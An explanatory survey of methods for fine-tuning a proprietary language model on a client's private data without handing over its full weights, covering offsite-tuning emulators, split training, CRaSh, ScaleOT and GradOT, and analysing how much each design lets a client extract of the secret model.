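# Fine-tuning a proprietary model on the client's side without releasing its full weights: emulators, partial sharing and the risk of extraction

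## The problem: secret weights, private data and a gradient that needs both

Fine-tuning is the further training of a trained model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, such as a hospital's notes or a law firm's contracts. Normally one machine holds both the model and the examples, which is difficult to arrange when they belong to different parties. The provider, which owns the model, wants to keep its weights secret because they were expensive to produce and anyone with a copy can run the model without paying. The client, which owns the examples, wants a tuned model but will not, or legally may not, hand the examples over. Researchers have proposed several ways to tune the model under these constraints, and others have studied how much of it a client could rebuild from what it receives in the process.

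According to *DP-SelFT* (2026), a paper on private fine-tuning, the most capable models are typically available only through a remote interface, and their owners offer fine-tuning for only some of them. Organisations with sensitive data therefore often use an open model that they can fine-tune in-house, even when it is weaker.

### Weights, gradients and adapters

A neural network is a chain of layers. A simple layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned values, the weights, and then applies a fixed non-linear function. Language models mostly use a more elaborate layer, the transformer layer. The version described in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) has four weight matrices for attention, the step in which tokens (words or pieces of words) influence one another, and two for a small network that processes each token separately. For each token, a layer passes the next layer a vector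 called the hidden state. The model turns the final layer's hidden state into logits, one score for each possible next token.

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output was. In a language model, it is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The gradient measures, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this on the next batch of examples. Fine-tuning is the same procedure, but it starts from trained weights instead of random ones.

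Full fine-tuning changes every weight. It is usually cheaper to train only an adapter, which may be a few of the model's own layers or a set of small added matrices. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the best-known method of adding matrices. Where a layer used to turn a hidden state h into hW, it now computes

hW + hAB

so that the effective weight matrix is W + AB. (Hu and colleagues write the product as BA, because they multiply from the other side.) W stays frozen. If W has d rows and d columns, A has d rows and only r columns, B has r rows and d columns, and r is far smaller than d. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged until training begins. In GPT-3, where d is 12,288, one such W holds about 151 million numbers, while A and B at rank 4 hold fewer than 100,000 between them. Hu and colleagues adapted two matrices per layer in this way and cut the file that they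 had to store for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

A file that small is easy to send back and forth, but training it still requires the full weights, because hW is still in the formula. LoRA only reduces the number of parameters that have to be trained. *Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) points out that all lightweight fine-tuning methods of this kind assume access to the full weights.

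Distillation means training one model to reproduce the outputs or internal values of another, and is routinely used to make smaller and cheaper versions of models. A provider can use it to make a weakened substitute to give to a client, who can also use distillation to copy the part of the model that the provider kept.

### Why the first layers need the middle

Suppose the client holds the first and last layers of a model, and the provider keeps the middle, the secret block. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, divide a model this way. Call the three parts f₁, f₂ and f₃, with weights θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃. For an input x with correct answer y,

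h₁ = f₁(x),  h₂ = f₂(h₁),  L = ℓ(f₃(h₂), y)

where L is the loss. To train the last part, the client needs h₂, the hidden state that comes out of the middle, and nothing else from the provider. The first part is harder. By the chain rule, its gradient is a product of three factors:

∂L/∂θ₁ = ∂L/∂h₂ · ∂h₂/∂h₁ · ∂h₁/∂θ₁

The client can compute the right-hand factor from its own layers and data, and the left-hand factor once it has h₂. The middle factor is the Jacobian of the secret block. It describes how each number leaving the block responds to each number entering it, and it depends on the secret weights. If the block were a single matrix M, so that h₂ = h₁M, the Jacobian would be M transposed. The Jacobian is still needed when the block is frozen, meaning that nobody updates θ₂, because a change in θ₁ can still affect the loss only through the block.

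So the client must hold the middle block, use a substitute whose Jacobian gives gradients in roughly the right direction, or get help from the party that has the real block. Xiao and colleagues call the substitute an emulator. It is a compressed, weaker version of the secret block that supplies approximate gradients. Help is feasible because the client needs only the product of the first two factors, not the Jacobian itself, and for each token that product is a vector the size of a hidden state. In split training, the client sends h₁ to that party and receives h₂, then sends ∂L/∂h₂ and receives ∂L/∂h₁. Jin and colleagues' protocol works this way, with the middle block frozen throughout.

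The client could try to avoid the backward pass by training only the last layers, but it would still need h₂ for every example, and Xiao and colleagues got better results from training layers at both ends than from training only the last few. It could also estimate the gradient with forward passes alone, by changing the adapter slightly and measuring how the loss changes. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that this method needs about 16 times as many training steps and 24 times as much communication when the whole computation runs under encryption.

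### Uploading the data, or shipping the model

The simplest arrangement is for the client to upload its data to the provider. Commercial fine-tuning services work this way; *PrivTune* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's, to which users send a file of examples. The weights never leave the provider, so the remaining risk to them is limited to what a customer can learn from the tuned model's answers. The client bears the risk to its data, and uploading medical records or customer files may itself break the rules the client must follow.

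Shipping the whole model to the client keeps the data at home, but the provider then has to trust the client, its staff and its computer security. In late January 2024 someone posted the files of an unannounced language model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of one of its older models. The damage was probably slight, since Mistral had retrained that model from Meta's openly available Llama 2 and had since moved on to other models. But the watermark had not prevented the leak, and no provider can recall weights once strangers have downloaded them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) reports that a 2025 California law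 requires the largest developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders.

Federated learning trains a model without moving the raw data, but it doesn't keep the weights secret. A central server sends the current model to every participant, each trains it on its own examples and returns only the changes, and the server averages these into a new model for the next round. Every participant needs a complete working copy to compute its changes, so a provider with secret weights faces the same risk as when it ships the model to a single client, but with more recipients, any one of whom could leak the weights through carelessness.

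### What the client might take, and from what

*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than a hundred papers on stealing models and preventing it, distinguishes the theft of a model's exact properties from the theft of its behaviour, the capability that customers pay for. For a provider that lets clients tune its model, the properties at stake are mainly the weights and the architecture, meaning the number, type and size of the layers. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists architecture as a separate target, because a rival can build on a good design without copying any weights. A client that runs even a few of the model's real layers can learn much of the architecture without any attack. It can see how wide the hidden states are and how a layer is built, though perhaps not how many layers the secret block has.

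Most research on model theft assumes a black box, where the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. A client that takes part in tuning often sees much more. Depending on the design, it may hold some of the true weights and see the hidden states on either side of the secret block, the gradients that come back through it, and the outputs of the finished model. Hidden states are especially revealing. If the block is again a single matrix M and the hidden states are 4,096 numbers long, each pair of h₁ and h₂ gives the client 4,096 linear equations in the entries of M. It takes 4,096 independent pairs to determine M completely, which is a few pages of text at one pair per token. Oliynyk and colleagues call this an equation-solving attack. A real block contains attention and non-linear functions, so an attacker would have to train a copy instead of solving for it, and how well that works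 is an empirical question.

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues proved in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) that for some networks the number of queries an attacker needs grows exponentially with the network's width. But they add that the proof covers attackers who see only inputs and outputs, and that extraction becomes practical for those who see more.

It also matters whether the client only records the data it handles or chooses its inputs to learn from the replies. Security researchers call a party honest-but-curious, or semi-honest, if it follows the protocol but infers what it can from the data it sees. Jin and colleagues assume this of the server, but here the concern is the client. Following the protocol restricts a client less than it seems to, because the client supplies its own training data and can include whatever it likes.

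Xie and colleagues tested both kinds of client. The provider's secret was a LoRA adapter on RoBERTa-large, an openly available language model with 355 million parameters. The attacking client trained an adapter of the same shape to reproduce the values it had received during tuning. When those values were hidden states, a single batch of 32 examples was enough to produce a copy that agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs in a sentiment task. When the client received only logits, recording them gained it little or nothing. A client that also added public sentences to its batches reached about 94% agreement, and it was still following the protocol because those sentences never entered the loss.

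For comparison with the 94%, a model that the client trained alone, without seeing anything of the provider's, agreed with the secret adapter on up to 92.2% of inputs in the three easier tasks. The hardest task, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, provides better evidence. There, the stronger attacker under each protocol agreed with the adapter on 82.9% to 93.0% of inputs, while the client's own model agreed on at most 72.4%. The conditions also favoured the attacker, who knew every weight except those of one small adapter. A secret block of several full layers has far more unknown weights, but even then, any reply that depends on them reveals some information about them.

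A client can extract the model in two ways. Exact extraction recovers the secret weights, up to changes that leave the function the same. Jagielski and colleagues point out that, in the common type of network they study, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out, or shuffling the neurons within a layer, doesn't change the output for any input. Functional extraction builds a copy that behaves like the secret model, whatever its weights. Jagielski and colleagues divide this into matching the original's answers, including its mistakes, and doing equally well at the task. The second is easier and is usually enough for a client who wants to stop paying. A common measure is the distillation ratio, the score of the attacker's copy divided by the score of the original. It has the same weakness as the 94% above, because a free model that copied nothing may already score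 well.

For large models, recovering the weights is much harder than functional extraction. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, judge complete recovery impractical at billions of parameters, though not the recovery of particular components. Functional extraction already happens on an industrial scale, from outputs alone. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...*, name six companies and refer to billions of tokens. A provider that sells access to its model therefore runs some risk of functional extraction whatever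 it does about tuning, so a tuning method should be judged by how much easier it makes the copying.

### What each design reveals

Two further designs, enclaves and encrypted training, rely on shielding. An enclave is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's owner cannot read, so a provider can place its weights on the client's computers. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes a scheme that releases the weights only to an approved program. In encrypted training, the two parties compute on numbers that at least one of them cannot read. The table covers what the client sees during training. Under any design, a client that may query the tuned model afterwards also sees its outputs.

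| Design | What the client sees | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading the data | Nothing of the model's interior | All weights |
| Shipping the model, including ordinary federated learning | Every weight | Nothing |
| Emulator | True weights of the adapter layers, and a compressed stand-in that may contain some true layers of the secret block | The rest of the secret block |
| Releasing most layers | True weights of all but a few layers | Weights of the hidden layers |
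| Split training | Weights of its own layers, plus hidden states and gradients at the cuts, for inputs it supplies | Weights of the secret block |
| Enclave | Encrypted weights, and whatever the approved program returns | Readable weights, if the hardware holds |
| Encrypted training | Whatever the protocol decrypts for it: logits in two earlier protocols that Xie and colleagues attacked, nothing that depends on the secret adapter in their own | Everything the protocol leaves encrypted |

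## Offsite-tuning: training against a compressed stand-in

Xiao and colleagues published the idea of the emulator in February 2023 under the name offsite-tuning. The client tunes the model alone. It receives one package from the provider at the start, returns one at the end, and exchanges nothing in between, so the emulator has to take the place of the secret block throughout training. A close imitation of the block gives good gradients and therefore a good tuned model, but it is also a risk for the provider, because a client that has one may no longer need the original.

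### One exchange in each direction

The procedure has five steps.

1. The provider cuts the model into its first few layers A₁, the middle E and the last few layers A₂. A₁ and A₂ together form the adapter, which here consists of the model's own layers. E is the secret block.
2. The provider compresses E into a smaller emulator, E\*.
3. It sends A₁, E\* and A₂ to the client, along with whatever else the client needs to run them, such as the table that turns tokens into vectors.
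4. The client joins the parts and trains on its private examples. E\* stays frozen. Only the adapter changes, from A₁ and A₂ to A₁′ and A₂′.
5. The client returns A₁′ and A₂′, and the provider puts them on either side of the original E.

The last step produces the plug-in model, which is A₁′ followed by E and A₂′. The provider keeps this model, so the client has to send its later inputs to the provider. Xiao and colleagues leave privacy at that stage to other methods.

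The client never sees the plug-in model during training, so it cannot use that model's score to choose training settings. In the language experiments, the researchers tried five learning rates (the size of each training step) and kept the one that gave the best emulator score, because a real client would have no better way to choose.

The method's weak point is the step that puts the tuned layers back into the full model. The client trained A₂ on the emulator's hidden states, but in the plug-in model A₂′ receives those of the real block. The client also updated A₁ using gradients that passed through the emulator. If E\* differs too much from E in its outputs or its gradients, the tuned layers will not suit the full model.

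### Uniform layer-drop

The compression that Xiao and colleagues settled on is layer-drop, which deletes whole layers and keeps the others unchanged. Their version spaces the surviving layers evenly. If the block has m layers, numbered 0 to m − 1, and k of them are to stay, the algorithm computes

stride = (m − 1) / (k − 1)

iⱼ = round(j × stride), for j = 0, 1, …, k − 1

and keeps the layers numbered i₀ to iₖ₋₁, in their original order. The first and last layers of the block always survive, which the researchers found beneficial. The algorithm needs no data and no training.

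A model can survive the loss of some layers because a transformer layer does not replace the hidden state it receives. It adds a correction to it, so that deleting the layer just passes the hidden state on uncorrected. The effect on the gradients follows from the Jacobian. If Jᵢ is the Jacobian of the correction that layer i makes, and I is the identity matrix, the Jacobian of the whole block is

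(I + Jₘ₋₁) ⋯ (I + J₁)(I + J₀)

and the emulator's is the same product with the factors of the deleted layers left out. When those layers make small corrections, the two products are close. They differ a little even in the factors they share, because the surviving layers now receive slightly different inputs. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *CRaSh*, compared hidden states across the layers of several language models and found that, beyond roughly the first five layers, neighbouring layers produce very similar ones. *ScaleOT* (2024) objects that layers still vary widely in importance, which even spacing ignores.

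OPT-6.7B, for example, has 32 layers and hidden states 4,096 numbers long (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022, *OPT*). Meta released its weights openly, so in these experiments it only stands in for a secret model. Xiao and colleagues used the configuration 2-18-2, meaning two trainable layers at the start, 18 frozen layers in the emulator and two trainable layers at the end. The secret block is then the middle 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, and the stride is 27/17, or about 1.59. Rounding its multiples to the nearest whole number keeps layers 0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10, 11, 13, 14, 16, 17, 19, 21, 22, 24, 25 and 27. Rounding down would keep 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 19, 20, 22, 23, 25 and 27. Both methods drop ten layers, no two of them adjacent.

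Including the four adapter layers, the client holds exact copies of 22 of the 32 original layers. A layer of this width has about 200 million weights, so the provider has withheld about two billion, less than a third of the model. The client also has the exact weights on both sides of every missing layer. It doesn't have the full model's hidden states at those points, because it never runs the full model, and the package doesn't mark where layers are missing.

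### Distilling the emulator

For two smaller models Xiao and colleagues added a second stage. They started from a layer-dropped emulator and trained it to reproduce the output of the full secret block, minimising the mean squared error

L = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖E\*(xᵢ) − E(xᵢ)‖²

where xᵢ is the hidden state that A₁ produces for the i-th of N samples of general text. GPT2-XL has 48 layers, and they cut its 44 middle layers to 16. OPT-1.3B has 24, and they cut its 20 middle layers to eight. Each emulator then went once through the first of 30 chunks of the Pile, a large public text collection.

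Distillation changes the emulator's weights, so the adapter's four layers are the only exact copies the client receives. The emulator's layers also started as exact copies, and may have changed only slightly after one pass over a thirtieth of a text collection. But the provider has also trained the emulator to behave like the secret block. Compared with plain layer-drop, distillation therefore gives the client less help with exact extraction and more with functional extraction.

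Distillation also takes computing time from the provider. Xiao and colleagues put it at a small fraction of the computation used in the original training, but they lacked the resources to distill their two larger models, and they concede that distillation may be impractical for bigger ones.

### Four scores and three conditions

Xiao and colleagues judge the method by four scores on the client's task:

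- zero-shot performance, the score of the original model before any tuning;
- emulator performance, the score of the tuned adapter with the emulator still in the middle (A₁′, E\*, A₂′);
- plug-in performance, the score of the tuned adapter with the original block restored (A₁′, E, A₂′);
- full fine-tuning performance, the score that somebody with both the full weights and the data would get by tuning the model directly.

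They then require that

zero-shot < plug-in

emulator < plug-in

plug-in ≈ full fine-tuning

If the first condition fails, the tuning was pointless. If the third fails, the client loses too much performance by keeping its data at home. The second matters to the provider because, as the researchers note, a client would be happy just to use the emulator if the tuned emulator did as well as the plug-in model. The performance gap is the plug-in score minus the emulator score. The condition requires only that this gap be positive, with no minimum size, yet the researchers treat a consistent gap as evidence that the provider's model stays private.

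### Results on language models

The tests covered four language models and eight benchmarks, mostly question answering. The table gives the average accuracy across the eight benchmarks, in percent, calculated from the individual scores that Xiao and colleagues published. The experiments date from 2023, and the models were small even then, the largest having 7.1 billion parameters.

| Model and emulator | Original layers the client holds unchanged | Zero-shot | Tuned emulator | Plug-in model | Full fine-tuning | Performance gap |
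|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, 2-16-2, distilled | 4 of 48 | 41.9 | 45.4 | 48.3 | 49.9 | 2.9 |
| OPT-1.3B, 2-8-2, distilled | 4 of 24 | 42.5 | 46.6 | 49.0 | 49.9 | 2.4 |
| OPT-6.7B, 2-18-2, layer-drop only | 22 of 32 | 48.5 | 35.6 | 53.0 | not run | 17.4 |
| BLOOM-7.1B, 2-12-2, layer-drop only | 16 of 30 | 46.0 | 42.0 | 52.1 | not run | 10.1 |

The first condition holds for every model on every benchmark, and the average gain over the untuned model is between 4.6 and 6.5 points. So an adapter trained against a crude substitute still works in the real model.

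On the two small models, the plug-in model also comes close to full fine-tuning, trailing by 1.6 points for GPT2-XL and 0.9 for OPT-1.3B, and it scores slightly higher on some benchmarks. The largest shortfall is on WebQuestions, where the model has to produce short factual answers. GPT2-XL scores 19.9% there, against 26.4% with full fine-tuning, and OPT-1.3B scores 26.2% against 31.2%. The researchers lacked the computing power to fully fine-tune the two larger models, so the third condition is untested where the performance gap is widest. *FedProxy* (2026), a later paper on tuning with many clients, reports that methods of this family consistently fall short of ordinary fine-tuning in its own experiments.

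The two small models have much smaller gaps than the two larger ones, but the pairs differ in both size and distillation, so the table cannot separate the two effects. In a second experiment, which isolates the effect of distillation, Xiao and colleagues tuned GPT2-XL and OPT-1.3B on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia text, with and without distilling the emulator. The score is perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 15 corresponds to a choice among 15 equally likely tokens.

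| Perplexity on WikiText | GPT2-XL | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned full model | 20.44 | 31.48 |
| Layer-drop only: tuned emulator | 30.48 | 18.44 |
| Layer-drop only: plug-in model | 19.69 | 14.63 |
| With distillation: tuned emulator | 17.64 | 15.54 |
| With distillation: plug-in model | 14.94 | 13.15 |
| Full fine-tuning | 13.58 | 12.52 |

Without distillation, the method hardly worked on GPT2-XL. The plug-in model reached 19.69, barely better than the untuned model's 20.44. Its emulator kept only 16 of the 44 middle layers, and the adapter trained against it fit the real block poorly. Distillation brought the plug-in model down to 14.94, most of the way to the score from full fine-tuning.

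But distillation improved the emulator more than the plug-in model, shrinking the gap between them from 10.8 to 2.7 for GPT2-XL and from 3.8 to 2.4 for OPT-1.3B. The accuracy gap on the eight benchmarks was also smaller with distillation. Zhang and colleagues, who also tested OPT-1.3B with plain layer-drop, got an average gap of 3.2 points, compared with 2.4 with distillation. On WebQuestions, their undistilled emulator slightly beat the plug-in model, 21.8% to 21.4%, so the second condition can fail even without distillation.

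### Which layers to train, and how to compress the rest

Two ablations, experiments that vary one part of a design at a time, explain the configuration. In the first, Xiao and colleagues varied the position of a fixed number of trainable layers. Splitting them between the two ends was clearly better than putting them all near the output, and also better than putting them all near the input. They reason that early and late layers encode different levels of abstraction, so an adapter with some of each suits a wider range of tasks.

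Adding more trainable layers did little to close the remaining gap to full fine-tuning, so the paper used two at each end. That suits the provider, which has to hand over every adapter layer in exact form. Even so, the four adapter layers of OPT-1.3B contain about 201 million weights. Using LoRA on those layers cut the number of weights the client trains to 590,000 and left the plug-in perplexity almost unchanged, at 13.20. LoRA doesn't keep any more of the model secret, because the client still needs the layers' original weights. Training too little also hurts performance. With BitFit, which adjusts only the constants a layer adds to its results, the plug-in perplexity on the same model rose to 17.88.

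The second ablation compared layer-drop with two other standard ways to shrink a model, magnitude-based pruning (which sets the smallest weights to zero) and quantization (which stores every weight with fewer digits). Layer-drop left a clear performance gap between the tuned emulator and the plug-in model, while the other two methods left no significant gap. Layer-drop also gave the best plug-in performance.

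The likely reason is that pruning and quantization were designed to preserve a model's behaviour. They keep every layer and change each weight slightly or not at all, so the compressed model computes nearly what the original does. Engineers use quantization to run models on cheaper hardware with little loss. A provider that sent a lightly quantized block would therefore give the client a working copy of its model. Stronger pruning or coarser quantization would eventually open a gap between the emulator's performance and the full model's, but it would also distort the gradients that the adapter needs. Deleting layers makes the emulator's answers much worse but leaves its gradients useful, at least on the models in this study.

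The damage was severe for OPT-6.7B, whose emulator had 22 of the original 32 layers. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best of four endings to a passage, the tuned emulator scored 27.9%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The plug-in model scored 52.1%.

### Speed and memory

The client needs less compute and memory because the emulator is smaller than the block it replaces. On one Nvidia A6000 graphics card, Xiao and colleagues found that full fine-tuning of GPT2-XL processed 957 tokens per second and used about 40 gigabytes of memory. Offsite-tuning with LoRA processed 6,257 tokens per second and used about 7 gigabytes, making it 6.5 times as fast with 5.6 times less memory.

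The figures in the paper's summary compare the method with the alternative that is slowest and uses the most memory. LoRA on the complete model already reached 1,992 tokens per second in 17 gigabytes, and using the emulator improves on that by about 3.1 times in speed and 2.4 times in memory. For OPT-1.3B the gains are about 2.5 and 2.0 times. The saving is still useful to a client with a single graphics card. The researchers could tune OPT-6.7B and BLOOM-7.1B on one card, which they could not do with the full models. But the largest models remain unmanageable, because an emulator with a third of GPT-3's layers would still take up more than a hundred gigabytes.

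### How much the performance gap protects

The claim that offsite-tuning protects the provider's model rests on the performance gap, and the published scores give several reasons to doubt it.

The gap compares the tuned emulator with the plug-in model, but the emulator can fall short of the plug-in model and still be better than anything the client could use before it received the package. This is true of both distilled language models. GPT2-XL's tuned emulator averages 45.4%, which is 3.5 points above the untuned full model, and OPT-1.3B's is 4.1 points above its untuned full model. The client ends up with a model that does its task better than the provider's original, and it can run this copy forever without paying. On some benchmarks the gap is also too small to mean much. On the 1,000 test questions in SciQ, a science benchmark, the GPT2-XL emulator scored 92.7% and the plug-in model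 93.2%, a difference of five questions.

The gap almost disappears for image models. Xiao and colleagues tested EVA and CLIP, which have about a billion parameters each. The adapter was four layers at each end plus the final classification step, with a distilled emulator in the middle. Over six image-classification datasets per model, the tuned emulator was never more than one point behind the plug-in model. For CLIP on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday images, the emulator scored 99.11% and the plug-in model 99.13%. In three of the twelve cases, the emulator beat full fine-tuning of the original model.

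The researchers suggest that large and small vision models perform almost equally well on these datasets, and they expect wider gaps on harder tasks. That is plausible, and it makes the vision results weak evidence of copying, because a small open model might have scored nearly as well without the provider's help. But it also means that the protection depends on the client's task, which the provider doesn't choose and may know little about. If a small model is good enough for that task, the client can keep the emulator and never return the adapter.

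The gaps of 10 and 17 points on the larger language models look much safer, but the emulator scores behind them come from a client that followed the instructions and trained only the four outer layers. Nothing prevents a client from also training the emulator's own layers or rearranging them. Zhang and colleagues built an emulator from the same number of OPT-6.7B's layers, with the provider withholding just as many, but they selected the layers differently and used some more than once to restore the lost depth. After tuning, it averaged 48.2% on the same eight benchmarks, compared with 35.6% for the evenly spaced emulator, and nearly matched the untuned full model.

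The gap also doesn't measure how many of the provider's original weights the client has received. Of the four language models, OPT-6.7B has the widest gap, and its client received the largest share of original layers, 22 of 32. BLOOM-7.1B ranks second in both gap and share. For the two distilled models, which have the smallest gaps, the provider released only the adapter layers in exact form. A provider that judged by the gap alone would conclude that its weights were safest where it had released the most. The OPT-6.7B emulator's low score shows that the remaining layers work badly without the missing ten, but not how hard it would be for someone to replace those ten.

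Xiao and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They say the performance gap shows that the method effectively preserves the provider's privacy, but in discussing limitations they write that they have not fully demonstrated that no information about the model or the data leaks. They leave to future research whether the full model can be reconstructed from the emulator and adapter, and they do not test such an attack. The gap nevertheless became the usual measure of privacy. *GradOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) still defines protecting the model's privacy as widening the gap.

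## Later emulators: choosing what to remove and what to distort

Uniform layer-drop chooses which layers to delete by position, regardless of what they do. Later methods measure the model first to decide what to delete. Some also distort the remaining layers to try to get an emulator that answers badly but still trains the adapter well. These methods usually produce a better plug-in model. It is less clear whether they protect the provider, because the client can keep the emulator, and most changes that help the adapter also improve the emulator.

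### CRaSh: repeating layers to restore depth

CRaSh stands for clustering, removing and sharing. Zhang and colleagues run 512 examples through the full model and average the hidden states after each layer into one vector per example. Let Sᵢ be the matrix of these vectors for layer i, with one row per example and each column centred on zero. The similarity of two layers is

CKA(Sᵢ, Sⱼ) = ‖SᵢᵀSⱼ‖² / (‖SᵢᵀSᵢ‖ · ‖SⱼᵀSⱼ‖)

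where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value is 1 if the two layers arrange the examples in the same pattern, up to rotation and scale, and close to 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

At the start, every layer is its own cluster. The algorithm repeatedly merges the two neighbouring clusters with the most similar outputs, until there are as many clusters as the emulator should have layers. The provider keeps the layer at the centre of each cluster and removes the others. The four trainable layers are spread through the remaining layers instead of being placed at the two ends. The client can then restore the lost depth by running remaining layers more than once, which adds no new weights.

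The provider has no access to the client's data, so it measures similarity on public tasks of the same type. When Zhang and colleagues used general Wikipedia text instead, plug-in scores were 0.8 to 2.4 points lower on the four benchmarks where they tested both.

Most of the benefit comes from the repetition. On OPT-1.3B, evenly spaced layers with the trainable ones spread out gave an average plug-in accuracy of 46.7%. Choosing the layers by clustering gave 46.2%, so clustering alone didn't help, although Zhang and colleagues credit it with a slight gain. Repeating layers raised the average to 48.4%. Repetition probably helps because neighbouring layers make similar corrections to the hidden state, so a repeated layer partly replaces its deleted neighbour. When the researchers replaced single layers of the full model with copies of others, the loss stayed low if the copy came from a nearby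 layer.

The client carries out the repetition, which Zhang and colleagues also describe as the most effective technique for reconstructing the original model, though it does not fully restore the original's performance. Their finding that a very small emulator can still be useful is more encouraging for a provider. An emulator with only six of OPT-6.7B's 32 layers, four of them trainable, produced an adapter that improved the full model.

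### ScaleOT: learned importance and small substitutes

*ScaleOT* measures a layer's importance by how much worse the model predicts text without it. Each layer i has an importance score sᵢ and a harmonizer, a small low-rank network that can take the layer's place. The provider trains both on public text by repeating three steps:

1. It draws a random number for each layer between 0 and σ(sᵢ), where σ is a function that squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. It splits the model into four groups of adjacent layers, keeps the half of each group with the higher numbers, and puts harmonizers in place of the other half.
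2. It trains those harmonizers to predict the next token, with the original layers frozen.
3. It draws three more mixtures in the same way and measures the loss of each on held-out text.

If the j-th mixture has loss Lⱼ, its reward is

rⱼ = e^(−Lⱼ) − (1/3) Σₜ e^(−Lₜ)

and each layer that the mixture kept has its score changed by

rⱼ · σ(sᵢ) · (1 − σ(sᵢ))

A layer's score therefore rises when mixtures that keep it predict better than the other mixtures sampled with them. This is reinforcement learning, because the scores are updated using a reward and no gradient passes through the choice of layers.

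The provider then makes the most important layer of each group trainable and replaces the least important quarter of the model with harmonizers. It also weakens the attention matrices in the remaining frozen layers. Any matrix W can be written as a sum of simple rank-one matrices, ordered by size:

W = Σₖ σₖuₖvₖᵀ

This is the singular value decomposition, and the sizes σₖ are called singular values. Keeping only the largest terms gives the closest approximation at that rank. The default setting removes about four-fifths of the terms. *ScaleOT* leaves the other half of each layer, the per-token network (MLP), at full rank, because compressing it hurt the plug-in model about as much as the emulator.

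For GPT2-XL on WikiText, weakening the attention raised the tuned emulator's perplexity from 16.62 to 20.65, slightly worse than the untuned full model's 20.44. The plug-in model's perplexity rose only from 14.60 to 15.95, a favourable trade for the provider. On LLaMA-7B, an openly available model from Meta, the same step lowered average plug-in accuracy from 61.4% to 58.2%, so the "negligible impact on utility" claimed in the paper's abstract does not hold for every model.

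ScaleOT also releases more of the model than uniform layer-drop does. Layer-drop gives the client 12 of OPT-1.3B's 24 layers, while ScaleOT replaces six and sends the other 18. Fourteen of those 18 have weakened attention, but their MLPs, which contain two-thirds of a layer's weights, are exact copies.

### GradOT: keep the gradient, raise the loss

Yao and colleagues start from the two aims of an emulator and write them as a single quantity to minimise:

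[L(plug-in) − L(full fine-tuning)] − λ · [L(tuned emulator) − L(plug-in)]

The first bracket is what the client loses by training against an emulator. The second is the performance gap, measured in loss, and λ sets how much it counts. (The paper's first equation has the sign of the second part reversed, but its later equations agree with this version.)

Nobody can compute these losses until the client has finished training, so the provider needs a substitute that depends only on the original model. Yao and colleagues treat compression as a change δ to the secret block's weights w. A Taylor expansion estimates the effect of a small change from the derivatives at the starting point:

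∇ℓ(w + δ) ≈ ∇ℓ(w) + Hδ

ℓ(w + δ) ≈ ℓ(w) + g·δ

Here ℓ is the loss, g is its gradient ∇ℓ(w), and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient shifts when each weight changes. A suitable compression has a small Hδ, so that the gradient barely moves, and a large positive g·δ, so that the loss rises. For each weight matrix i, the two requirements give the compression score

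score(δᵢ) = ‖Hᵢδᵢ‖₁ − λ · gᵢ·δᵢ

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values, and lower is better. Suppose that deleting either of two parts of a matrix would shift the gradient by 0.3, but deleting the first would raise the loss by 0.02 and deleting the second would lower it by 0.02. With λ = 10 the scores are 0.1 and 0.5, so the provider deletes the first part. An ordinary compression method would prefer to delete the second.

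The Hessian is far too large to compute. A single attention matrix in OPT-1.3B has about 4.2 million weights, so its Hessian would have over 17 trillion entries. Yao and colleagues approximate it with a standard method that needs only two much smaller matrices:

Hᵢ ≈ average over examples of (aaᵀ) ⊗ (bbᵀ)

The vector a is the input to the weight matrix, b is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output, and ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. The average covers 1,500 examples from public tasks.

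The score then guides two kinds of compression. In attention, the provider decomposes each matrix into singular values, as in ScaleOT, but uses the score to decide which terms survive. The largest 5% always stay, because the Taylor estimate fails if δ is too big. For a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, compressed to a fraction r of its size, the number of terms kept is

r · d_in · d_out / (d_in + d_out)

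For OPT-1.3B, r is 0.4 and both dimensions are 2,048, so about 410 of the 2,048 terms survive.

The MLP expands the hidden state into a longer vector and then contracts it. Each position in the longer vector is a channel, with one column of weights leading in and one row leading out. The provider deletes the channels that score best for deletion, keeping 70% of all channels in OPT-1.3B and 80% in the models with about 7 billion parameters. In total, the emulator retains 60% of the secret block's parameters in the smaller model and 70% in the larger ones. The remaining channels keep their exact original weights. The emulator also keeps every layer, so the client learns how deep the secret block is.

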